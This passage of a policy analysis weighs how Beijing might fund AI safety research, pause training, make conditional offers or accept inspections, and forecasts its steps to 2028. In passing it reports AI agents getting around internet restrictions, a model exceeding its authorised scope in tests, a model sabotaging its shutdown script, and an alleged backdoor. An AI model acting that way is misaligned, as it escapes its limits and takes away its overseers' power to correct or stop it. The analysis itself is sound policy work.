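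Joint projects with foreign institutes would show foreigners how Chinese researchers test models and what they find. As a small precedent, Singapore has worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a CnAISDA member, on provoking models to reveal their weaknesses. The United States has put the academy on its Entity List, which restricts exports to it, so the lack of a project with Americans is weak evidence of Beijing's intentions. China would also learn foreign testing methods, as it would from joint work on verification devices. A project would be more convincing if both sides tested a leading Chinese model and either could publish without the other's consent.

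### How funding can change later policy

Research funding creates jobs for people who may later influence the government. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, also chairs the AI safety group of TC260, the national standards committee. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March 2026, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to AI Safety in China.

Zhou's vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national computer emergency team, a police research institute and a state centre for security evaluation, so they may care more about other dangers. But he now has a say in what Chinese standards require, partly because the state built him a laboratory.

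Advisers may already have influenced Chinese policy. In September 2024, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, both professors at Tsinghua, signed an international statement calling on governments to set up institutions for AI emergencies. In February 2025, China's emergency plan listed AI security incidents. In April 2025, Xi called for "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" at a Politburo study session, and he used nearly the same list in his July 2026 speech. Singer and colleagues suggest that the group around CnAISDA may be influencing the leadership. The order of events does not prove this, since Chinese officials make emergency plans for most things and may have included AI without prompting.

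Experts who depend on the state may also learn to avoid unwelcome subjects. ChinaTalk argues that government attention cannot replace independent organisations, which can develop an idea before officials decide that it matters. That is a good reason to give some of the money to independent organisations, though the state-funded posts can still be useful.

How Beijing pays will affect how long this influence lasts. It can quietly let a one-off grant lapse when priorities change, but a thousand permanent posts would be harder for Xi's successor to abolish because the researchers and their universities would object. Permanent posts would also give young people another career option. According to ChinaTalk, a Chinese graduate who worries about AI risk is still expected to find a "real" job eventually.

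## Holding back without waiting for the United States

A government worried about AI risk might slow its AI developers down to give safety research time to catch up. If China did this without a matching promise from the United States, it could lose more than it would from most of the steps discussed so far, because it is already behind and would fall further behind.

### Five forms of restraint

In a training pause, a developer stops a run or postpones the next one, for a fixed period or until it has met some condition. The developer can use the chips to serve customers in the meantime, so it mainly loses time.

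A compute cap limits the number of operations in any single training run. It holds developers back only if they would otherwise exceed it. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would not yet affect any Chinese developer.

A ban on recursive self-improvement would forbid AI systems that design and train their own successors without human direction. It would be hard to define, because engineers everywhere already use AI to write code and run experiments. China could also give up a lot by adopting such a ban, because it is short of chips and would benefit greatly from software that finds more efficient ways to use them.

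A developer can also delay releasing a finished model. This protects the public from misuse, but the company can still run the model on its own computers, so delay does less to prevent a loss of control.

The last form is a conditional offer, in which one side promises to stop if the other does. The side making the offer gives up nothing until the other accepts.

### What American companies did in 2026

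On 18 August, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. After an agent in a training run got around internet restrictions on 20 September, the company paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

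Anthropic postponed the start of its next training run from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to protect its weights better and to improve the model's alignment with human values, and it is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He put the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months.

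OpenAI's pauses followed accidents that had already embarrassed it, so they may have been partly damage control. Anthropic's delay is harder to explain that way, though a reputation for caution also helps its business. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said that slowing down had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

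Beijing saw two American companies slow down, but this was not American policy. When Amodei called for a global slowdown in September, President Trump played down the idea and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026).

### What China has said about slowing down

No Chinese ministry or company appears to have announced a comparable pause in training. The nearest parallel, DeepSeek's policy on publishing weights, does not restrict training.

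On 14 September, Reuters asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about the calls for a slowdown from Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that all parties should promote "open and inclusive" AI development, and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper sound global governance (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*, 2026). He did not say whether anybody should slow down.

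Bloomberg then asked Guo to elaborate, and to say how China assessed the risk that people would use AI to produce biological weapons. According to the transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026*, Guo went further, saying that the faster AI develops, the more important it is to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He cited the new version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, published the day before, but did not mention biological weapons or a slowdown. Lianhe Zaobao reports that he also said a few countries or companies could hardly find an effective solution on their own, which is an argument against unilateral restraint.

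Guo's answers are poor evidence of indifference, because even a concerned Chinese government would probably have rejected Amodei's proposal. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the world, and he wanted to combine a slowdown with tighter controls on chips, chipmaking equipment and Chinese use of foreign data centres. He expected these measures to widen the American lead considerably over three to five years. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lianhe Zaobao that such measures could be justified on security grounds, but would become competition policy if they were judged by whether they delayed China.

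Chinese experts were blunter at a Hong Kong forum that Free Press Journal described in December. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy. But he would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategies, wanted evidence and market forces, rather than powerful people with vested interests, to set the pace.

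Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, has proposed defining when developers should slow or halt training. This is more useful than a general call for caution because, if Beijing adopted such a definition, foreigners could check whether developers had slowed or stopped when they were supposed to.

It is difficult to choose a trigger that anyone can recognise in time. Xue Lan, the Tsinghua professor who chaired the Hong Kong session, warned that companies may not know beforehand when a model will cross the limits set for it. A trigger would therefore have to include early signs, such as a model sabotaging its shutdown script in a test. Liu's idea has no legal force, and a proposal from a think tank lets Beijing see how foreigners react without committing itself.

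### Restraint or a shortage of chips

If Chinese developers trained fewer or smaller models, outsiders would struggle to tell whether they were slowing down deliberately or were short of chips, because China trains with less compute than the United States.

Restraint could easily be confused with other reasons for buying few chips, as the case of Nvidia's H200 shows. In November 2026, the H200 was the most advanced chip that Chinese companies could buy with an American licence. Bessent said on 20 November that they had ordered very few because China was building its own chips, The Straits Times reports. A country that wanted to train less would also order fewer chips. By then, supply had stopped too. Nvidia said on 17 November that it was no longer shipping the licensed chips to China, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. On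 16 November, the US Commerce Department had tightened its controls, including on foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

Beijing does not claim that its companies are holding back. Guo called the American controls "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". If Chinese officials presented smaller training runs as prudence in 2027, analysts would have good reason to ask whether the November controls were the real cause.

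Suppose that no Chinese company starts a large training run for six months, and that a shortage alone would cause such a gap half the time. Suppose also that a concerned government would have a 20 per cent chance of ordering a pause, and a government that was only positioning would have a 2 per cent chance. The chance of a gap is then 60 per cent under a concerned government and 51 per cent under a positioning one. Seeing the gap would raise an outsider's estimate that the government is concerned from 30 per cent to only about 34 per cent. If outsiders knew that the government had ordered the pause, the estimate would rise to 81 per cent.

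Several kinds of evidence could tell restraint from shortage.

| What outsiders would look for | Shortage of chips | Deliberate restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | All in use | Some idle, or moved from training to other work |
| Finished models | Released when ready | At least one held back while rivals gain users |
| Effect of new chips | Training soon speeds up | Training stays slow until a stated condition is met |
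| Developers affected | Those with the fewest chips first | All the leading ones, including the best supplied |
| Purchases abroad | Companies seek licences, rented capacity or smuggled chips | Companies buy less, and do not make up for it at home |

Idle computing capacity is the most direct sign of holding back, but capacity can also sit idle for lack of demand. In 2025 MIT Technology Review cited Chinese reports that up to 80 per cent of new computing capacity was unused, because local governments and investors had built data centres that few customers wanted. To show restraint, the idle chips would have to be ones that leading developers normally use for training, which outsiders could confirm only with some of the checks described in the section on verification.

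A company's decision to withhold a finished model is easier to interpret than a decision not to train one, because a shortage of training chips can't explain it. The company might still lack the chips to serve customers. Publishing the test result that led to the delay would help rule out that explanation, especially if the company also declined to license the model to someone with more chips.

### Why a concerned government might still refuse

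Even clear evidence that China was not holding back would be a weak guide to its motives. A pause by the country that is behind averts only part of the risk, because the leading country can keep building more capable systems. V is therefore smaller in the separating condition.

If a pause costs 5 and averts the full risk, it distinguishes the two governments in the original example, whose limits were 9 and 4. But if four-fifths of the danger remains because American companies keep going, V falls from 6 to 1.2 for the concerned government and from 1 to 0.2 for the positioning one. Their limits fall to 4.2 and 3.2, so neither government pauses. A pause would then distinguish them only if it cost more than 3.2 and no more than 4.2.

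An analyst might therefore put the chance of China pausing on its own at 5 per cent if it is concerned about catastrophic risk and 1 per cent if it is only positioning itself. An analyst who began with a 30 per cent estimate that China is concerned would lower it only to 29 per cent if China refused to pause, but would raise it to 68 per cent if China did pause.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a slowdown by the United States, the current leader, would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to use. One way to use them is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. The Los Angeles Times reports that American security agencies accused Chinese developers in September of doing this aggressively and maliciously, while China's Commerce Ministry called distillation common practice.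 If Chinese progress depends partly on American models, an American pause would delay both countries, while a Chinese pause would delay only China.

Being behind also gives Beijing early warning without any sacrifice on its part. With a gap of six to 12 months, Chinese developers can see which dangerous abilities appear in American models before their own models acquire them. A worried official could reasonably decide to wait until American models cause trouble before stopping work on Chinese ones. This excuse weakens as Chinese models approach the frontier, and would disappear if one of them took the lead.

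The argument that restraint is pointless without Washington does not apply to every risk. Beijing can act alone to reduce the risk of a Chinese model escaping from a Chinese laboratory, whatever OpenAI does. It can also reduce the risk from weights that criminals can download, since the most capable American models are not available for download. If officials allowed the release of an open-weight model that had done very well on a test of designing pathogens, that would therefore be much stronger evidence of indifference than a refusal to pause training.

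A unilateral pause might also persuade the United States to follow, since it would answer the American objection that China would not stop. If the pause in the example created a one in four chance that the United States would stop too, V for the concerned government would rise from 1.2 to 2.4 and its limit to 5.4, so it would accept the cost of 5. The positioning government's limit would still be only 3.4. What worried officials in Beijing would do therefore depends on how they judge American politics, and Trump's remarks in September gave them little encouragement.

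### Offers to stop if the other side stops

A conditional offer largely avoids this problem. China would pause only if the United States did, so it would not fall further behind, and the pause would avert much more of the risk than if China paused alone. Neither government appears to have made such an offer on AI training. Amodei's plan was nearly the opposite, since it asked China to cooperate while the United States restricted China's access to chips. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted by the Los Angeles Times, asked what cooperation on those terms would look like.

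But an offer is also easy to make insincerely. Suppose China loses 8 from a joint pause, and either kind of government gains 2 from a slower American rival and 3 from praise. The concerned government gains from a joint pause, because 6 + 3 + 2 is more than 8. The positioning government has a net loss of 2 if Washington accepts, but gains 3 if Washington refuses, because it gets the praise without having to pause. It will therefore make the offer as long as it thinks the chance of acceptance is below 60 per cent.

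While an American president rejects any slowdown, a Chinese offer to pause would be weak evidence of concern. It would become a real test if the White House changed its mind, or if Beijing made the offer hard to dismiss by naming a date, a compute limit and the inspections it would accept. Beijing could also start the pause before Washington answered and end it if no reply came within a few months. It would have given up some development time before knowing whether anyone would follow.

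President John F. Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Less than two months later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. The United States was ahead, both sides had just completed large series of tests, and each could detect the other's atmospheric explosions from abroad. China has none of these advantages with AI training runs.

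Sun suggests that the two governments begin with limited, verifiable risks that neither wants. The Dialogue is the natural place for an offer, but Free Press Journal reports that Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, did not appear to have met to discuss AI at the November summit in Shenzhen.

### How earlier acts of restraint were received

On 6 August 1985, the 40th anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to join it. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times, and it lasted almost 19 months. Soviet weapons designers lost more than a year of testing, while the United States carried out more than 20 tests. But officials in the Reagan administration dismissed the moratorium as propaganda, partly because the Soviet Union had just finished an intensive series of tests and had less need for more. Critics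 could make the same objection to a Chinese AI pause, because a shortage of chips already limits China's AI development.

Gorbachev's best answer was to let American seismologists set up instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, which they did in July 1986 under an agreement between the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American group. This gave up some of the secrecy around the site and showed that foreigners could monitor a test ban from inside the country. In August, the US House of Representatives voted 234 to 155 to stop funding all but the smallest tests for a year if the Soviet Union also held off. The moratorium had persuaded many legislators within a year, but it never persuaded the administration, and Congress dropped the measure before it became law. The Soviet Union resumed testing after an American test in February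 1987.

Gorbachev's troop cuts were more convincing. On 7 December 1988, he told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would reduce its forces by 500,000 within two years, whatever the West did, and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. The tanks' departure could be seen by satellite. The decision also hurt him politically at home, where Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev stepped down as chief of the General Staff at the same time. Sceptics could still point out that the cuts had a large side benefit, since the Soviet economy could no longer support such an army.

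Many Europeans were persuaded almost at once. The new administration of George H. W. Bush spent months reviewing its policy, and in May 1989 Bush still said that Moscow would have to earn a new relationship. He was ready to cooperate by the time he met Gorbachev in Malta that December, though the fall of the Berlin Wall was much of the reason. Even a large and visible sacrifice took about a year to have its full effect on the government it mattered to most.

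If China were nine months behind and paused for a year to convince Washington, it would end up 21 months behind, assuming that American companies kept their pace and China did not learn from them during the pause. A shorter pause would set China back less, but it might end before foreign officials made up their minds.

China's own moratorium on nuclear tests is less dramatic but has lasted much longer. China conducted its 45th test on 29 July 1996, began the moratorium the next day and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September. This was a considerable sacrifice, because the United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests and had far more data for designing and maintaining warheads. But the other four recognised nuclear powers had already stopped testing, and China had continued through their moratoriums, despite foreign protests, until it finished its series. A government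 that was concerned about AI but behind in developing it might likewise restrain itself once the leaders had done so.

The moratorium helped to persuade other governments that China would accept the treaty, which China and the United States have both signed but not ratified. Even after two decades, American officials did not fully trust China. In a 2020 report, the State Department raised concerns about activity at China's Lop Nur test site and the possibility of very small explosions, which are hard to detect from abroad. Patell and Guest note that a reputation for restraint makes a country's later promises more credible. China's record on testing could therefore make a promise to pause AI training somewhat more credible, but probably not to American officials who suspect that it tested in secret.

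## Which of these steps Beijing might take

A training pause would almost certainly need Xi Jinping's personal approval, whereas a ministry could issue a testing rule or start a research fund with only his general support. How likely Beijing is to take a step therefore depends partly on which officials would lose from it and whether they could block it.

### Who decides, and what they want

Xi heads the party commissions that oversee the armed forces, national security and the internet. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who gave the "gray rhino" warning in Davos, heads the party's science and technology commission. Both want economic growth and less dependence on American technology. The party is due to choose its leaders for the next five years at a congress in late 2027. Officials who hope for promotion will be reluctant to slow a favoured industry or report an embarrassing accident before then.

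The ministries, the military and the companies have narrower interests. The last two columns are inferences from what each has done so far.

| Who | What they control | What they might gain from a safety measure | What they would probably resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator | Registration of public AI services | Authority over more kinds of AI risk | A new regulator for the most capable models |
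| Commerce Ministry | Export bans and licences | Leverage over foreign buyers | Giving up controls that it could trade for chips |
| Planning commission | Data-centre plans, reviews of foreign takeovers | Fewer scandals in an industry it promotes | A cap on compute |
| Science Ministry | State research programmes | Larger budgets | Foreign access to training records |
| People's Liberation Army | Its own AI systems | Weapons that reliably obey orders | Notice of tests, foreign observers |
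| Leading AI companies | Weights, data and engineers | A rule that also binds their rivals | Delays that American companies don't face |

Officials also depend on the companies for information. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in China and the United States. Companies, universities and safety groups have much of the knowledge about frontier risks, while governments have the power to act on it. A Chinese official deciding whether a model is too dangerous to publish may therefore have to rely on information from the company that wants to publish it.

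### Development and security in the decisions of 2026

In 2014 Xi called development the foundation of security and security the precondition of development. Chinese rules on generative AI repeat the idea, and Webster concludes that the government insists on both and has not yet decided how to balance them. Its recent decisions suggest that it puts security first when foreigners might obtain Chinese technology, but development first when the danger is what a Chinese model could do.

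The Manus case shows the first half of the pattern. Press reports valued Meta's purchase of the startup at more than $2 billion, and according to ChinaTalk, the planning commission led the security review that reversed the deal. Officials accepted that other founders would find it harder to sell to a foreign buyer. In July, by contrast, they let Moonshot publish the weights of Kimi K3, although British and American testers had just reported that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

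October's draft export rules, which are stricter on private sales than on publication, fit the same pattern. ChinaTalk points to a 2020 speech in which Xi said that protecting intellectual property bears on national security. An official who shares this view can sincerely describe a rule that protects company secrets as a security measure, even if it does nothing about catastrophic risk.

The planning commission tried to serve both aims on 3 November. According to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀* (2026), Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of its innovation department, promised faster work on an AI law and on safety standards for a model's whole life cycle. Developers are to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. But Wang also promised transition periods and "sandboxes", in which companies can experiment under supervision. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn* adds that the government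 will keep encouraging open AI throughout the five-year plan that ends in 2030.

China's cabinet, the State Council, put a draft AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it off the plan for 2025. Free Press Journal reports that Beijing confirmed in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on an AI law.

The five-year plan also mentions "trigger-based" regulation (触发式监管), under which officials mostly leave a new industry alone until it crosses some threshold. If they treat frontier models this way, Beijing's strictest measures will probably come after an accident.

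### Reasons to act and reasons to hold back

Singer and colleagues predicted in 2025 that a major incident could quickly shift Beijing's attention from promoting innovation to managing risk. They also thought Chinese leaders might worry more about dangers arising inside China than about foreign products that most citizens can't use. Events after the Hugging Face break-in partly support the first prediction, since the break-in was followed by a new safety framework, draft bans on malicious code and the planning commission's announcement. But the best-known accidents happened at American companies, so a Chinese official could conclude that Americans are the ones who need to slow down.

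The break-in also gave supporters of open weights an argument. Xiao says an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the OpenAI agents. Around the same time, China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude. Chinese fear of AI incidents is therefore partly fear of American software, and Beijing can reduce that fear by using Chinese models.

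Beijing wants to be treated as Washington's equal, so it is more likely to take steps jointly with the United States than alone, which could look like obedience to American demands. Xi and Trump agreed in May to restart official AI talks, last held in May 2024, and the September summit made them regular.

Suspicion of American motives makes Beijing less likely to take almost any step that involves foreigners. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, an account tied to the state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's rise. Thorbecke thinks the hard part is persuading officials that AI safety is not another name for holding China back.

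They have some reason for their suspicion. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* describes a visit to Washington where several people said the United States should first tighten export controls and restrict distillation, so that it would feel safe enough to slow down. Nobody could say clearly how large a lead would be enough. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

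American chip controls make some steps harder, but they also give Beijing a reason to bargain. In November the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the latest controls, and the US-China trade truce comes up for renewal on 10 January 2027. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero called Trump "Xi's best option" and said that China needed to stop the spiral of export controls, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. Beijing might therefore offer a safety measure in return for access to chips. Such a measure could still reduce the risk, but it would be weaker evidence of concern because Beijing would also be getting chips.

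Concern for economic growth weighs mainly against pauses and limits on open weights. Chinese open models accounted for 17.1 per cent of global downloads over the past year, compared with 15.8 per cent for American ones, according to research by MIT and Hugging Face cited by ifeng. Safety research and tests that seldom stop a release put little growth at risk. Concern for secrecy weighs mainly against inspections, military openness and honest accident reports.

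### What China has accepted from inspectors

China has often let international inspectors in. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs counts 710 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention by March 2025. Of the 39 inspections in 2016, 28 were at sites that handled chemicals with civilian uses, according to the official report *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2016)*, which mentions on-site sampling and analysis in only one of the 28. The other 11 concerned chemical weapons that Japanese forces had abandoned in China. China benefits from these inspections because Japan has to pay for destroying the weapons.

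The Chemical Weapons Convention was fairly easy for China to accept. An international body inspects all members under the same rules, and staying out would have hurt China's large chemical industry because the treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with non-members. Chemical weapons also added little to China's military strength, since it already had nuclear weapons. Computing power is much more valuable to Beijing, so China's good record with chemical inspections is weak evidence that it would open its data centres to inspectors.

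China has accepted much less at its nuclear sites. As a recognised nuclear power, it doesn't have to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that civilian material stays out of weapons. Under a voluntary agreement in force since 1989, China lists civilian facilities, which it can later remove, and the IAEA chooses which to inspect. The IAEA has chosen only a few, including a research reactor and an enrichment plant that uses Russian centrifuges.

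China and eight other countries also agreed in 1997 to publish their stocks of civilian plutonium every year. China stopped after reporting its stock for 2016, although it was building plants that would produce more. Beijing could end a voluntary registry of AI chips the same way, by not publishing the next edition.

China also hosts monitoring stations for the nuclear test-ban treaty, which it has signed but not ratified. The treaty organisation certified the first of them only around the end of 2016, twenty years after China signed.

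Talks are easier to stop than inspections. American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023, but in July 2024 Beijing suspended further talks in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. A dispute unrelated to AI could end the AI talks in the same way.

In July 2021 China rejected a World Health Organization plan for a second inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, which would have included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. Beijing might similarly refuse a foreign investigation if a Chinese AI model escaped from a laboratory and caused harm abroad.

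Beijing has been most willing to accept checks when an international body applied them to every country's civilian sites. For AI, this suggests that it would prefer inspectors from the United Nations or WAICO to American ones. But Washington rejects this kind of arrangement. Trump told the APEC meeting in Shenzhen that the United States would not allow any "globalist" regulation of AI, Interfax-Ukraine reports.

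China stopped nuclear testing only after finishing its series of tests. So it may accept limits on AI training only once it has enough chips and good enough models to feel secure, which will probably take longer than two years.

### How analysts judge Beijing's sincerity

MIRI is the most hopeful. It sees the statements in its memo as evidence that China wants to coordinate, and it cites The Economist's view that a July 2024 party document was Xi's clearest signal yet that he took fears of an AI catastrophe seriously. The document listed AI risks alongside biohazards and natural disasters. But MIRI's evidence is almost entirely statements. Qian complains that Americans mistake Beijing's stated ambitions in AI for achievements, and readers of Beijing's safety documents can make the same mistake. The clearest evidence against MIRI's view would be Beijing turning down a serious American offer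 to limit AI development on equal terms.

In a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment, Singer and colleagues say officials back China's AI safety association mainly because they want to take part in global discussions. Their test was whether top leaders would engage with frontier safety at the Shanghai conference in July 2025 and whether concrete commitments would follow. Xi's warning about loss of control a year later meets the first part better than anything said in 2025, but the second is still largely unmet. Mandatory tests of Chinese frontier models for catastrophic risks should change their minds.

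Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official, is more pessimistic about cooperation than about Chinese motives. VOA reports that he said the September summit may already have achieved close to the most the relationship can bear. He thinks China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes any cooperation harder. The lack of visible follow-up in November supports his pessimism about cooperation. A written exchange of testing methods, or a real warning sent through the incident channel, would be evidence against it.

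Paul Triolo, the consultant who thinks both countries first need domestic reporting rules, is more concerned with whether the incident channel can work. He told VOA that it could stay useful when relations are tense, but that how long it lasts would depend on how the two governments protect sensitive information. If Washington used a Chinese accident report to justify sanctions, Beijing would probably stop sending reports. Triolo would have the best reason to become more optimistic if China passed a law forcing companies to report incidents.

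Webster expects that cyber threats against China itself could eventually persuade Beijing to close its models. He would have to reconsider if attackers used a Chinese open-weight model against Chinese hospitals or power stations and officials still allowed the open release of its successor. A crackdown caused by political dissent would also contradict his view. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Thorbecke quotes, similarly expects self-interest to drive decisions about safety in both countries.

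Xiao thinks the obstacles are more political than technical and asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before they meet. The American controls of 16 November came three days before the Shenzhen summit. But Xiao also criticises Beijing for not setting out a clear public agenda for the talks. If Washington imposed no new sanctions or restrictions for several months and Beijing still proposed nothing specific, it would be much harder to blame American pressure.

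### What Beijing is likely to do by the end of 2028

In these forecasts, "likely" means a probability above 60 per cent, "possible" means 20 to 60 per cent, and "unlikely" means below 20 per cent. The forecasts are rough judgments, and each applies to the specific step in the first column.

| Step | Forecast | Weaker form it would probably take | US move that would help | US move that would hinder |
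|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign checks where leading models are trained | Unlikely | A pilot at a university cluster | Opening a comparable American site | Using declarations to find smuggled chips |
| A ban on publishing models with specified dangerous abilities | Possible | Quiet refusals of export licences | Sharing tests of these abilities | Sanctions on Chinese open-weight developers |
| A legal duty to test leading models for dangerous abilities | Likely | Unpublished tests that rarely stop a release | Exchanging test methods | Punishing companies for published failures |
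| Notice of major military AI tests | Unlikely | A written promise of human control | Confirming the same promise in writing | A large arms sale to Taiwan |
| A national safety research programme with its own budget | Likely | Grants that also cover content control | Allowing joint research | Banning research collaboration |
| A training pause without an American promise | Unlikely | A rule against AI that rewrites its own goals | A pause that inspectors can confirm | Tying a pause to a larger American lead |

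Foreign checks at a site where DeepSeek or Alibaba trains its best models are the least likely of the six steps. They would expose China's chip shortage while Washington is tightening its export controls, and officials have few domestic reasons to want them. A verification pilot seems more plausible, because Chinese experts already work with foreigners in this area and WAICO will need projects to show its members.

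Beijing could ban the publication of dangerous models suddenly, because ministries could turn the planned automatic licence into a real review without waiting for an AI law. DeepSeek has made a ban easier to justify by writing that the question is seldom whether to release a model but through which channel and on what conditions, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). Most likely, companies will offer their most dangerous models only through an API, perhaps after officials privately ask them to. Beijing would probably impose a public ban only after a serious attack on Chinese targets. American sanctions on open-weight developers would make a ban less likely, because officials would not want to appear to give in. Sanctions would also leave those developers with fewer foreign customers to lose, so a ban would then be weaker evidence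 of concern.

Testing rules would suit most of the people involved, since regulators would gain power and companies could tell foreign customers that the state had checked their models. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety results with any release over the past year, according to Concordia AI figures cited by Thorbecke, so the law would change the practices of about half of them.

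The rules may first cover less severe risks. Data leaks and hallucinations were among the concerns when Chinese authorities began building a safety benchmark for large models in July, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). Officials will probably add tests for cyberattacks and pathogens before tests of whether a model resists shutdown. Through 2028, they are unlikely to publicly stop a leading company's launch because its model failed.

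Beijing is also likely to require incident reporting at home, since the planning commission has announced such a requirement in outline. Gong Ke, the expert who wants evidence and market forces to set the pace of AI, also supports mandatory reporting. He compared AI to civil aviation, which keeps innovating under strict safety rules, and urged China and the United States to agree on what counts as an accident, Free Press Journal reports. Beijing will probably warn Washington about an accident that has already crossed a border, but it is unlikely to report one that stayed inside a Chinese laboratory.

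On military AI, Beijing is unlikely to agree to more than a sentence in the planned US-China action plan. The army would see little benefit in giving notice of its AI tests, and Xi can promise human control without giving such notice. A few meetings between US and Chinese officers are possible, but they could be cancelled over Taiwan at any time.

A safety research programme is the easiest of the six for Beijing. The Science Ministry and the universities would welcome the money, and no company would have to delay a product. It would be hard to tell whether the programme reached 1 per cent of public AI spending, because Beijing would probably publish a total without a list of projects. Xiao wants researchers to be able to meet foreigners without fearing trouble when they next travel. Hong Kong is a possible meeting place. Its justice secretary, Paul Lam, presented the city as a platform for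 dialogue between the mainland and other countries at the December forum where Gong spoke (谢, 2026, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理*).

Beijing could forbid AI systems that rewrite their own goals, since even Gao Wen, who called development "paramount", accepts limits on them. China would sacrifice little by doing so unless the ban also covered the automated research that Chinese developers increasingly want to use. Beijing could also make a conditional offer to pause, particularly at the United Nations, where it would gain credit even if Washington refused.

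A serious accident in China would raise the chances of a real pause more than any American offer would. Regulators stopped Ant's share sale within days, and they could halt one company's training just as fast. Foreigners might learn of the halt only when an expected model was not released.
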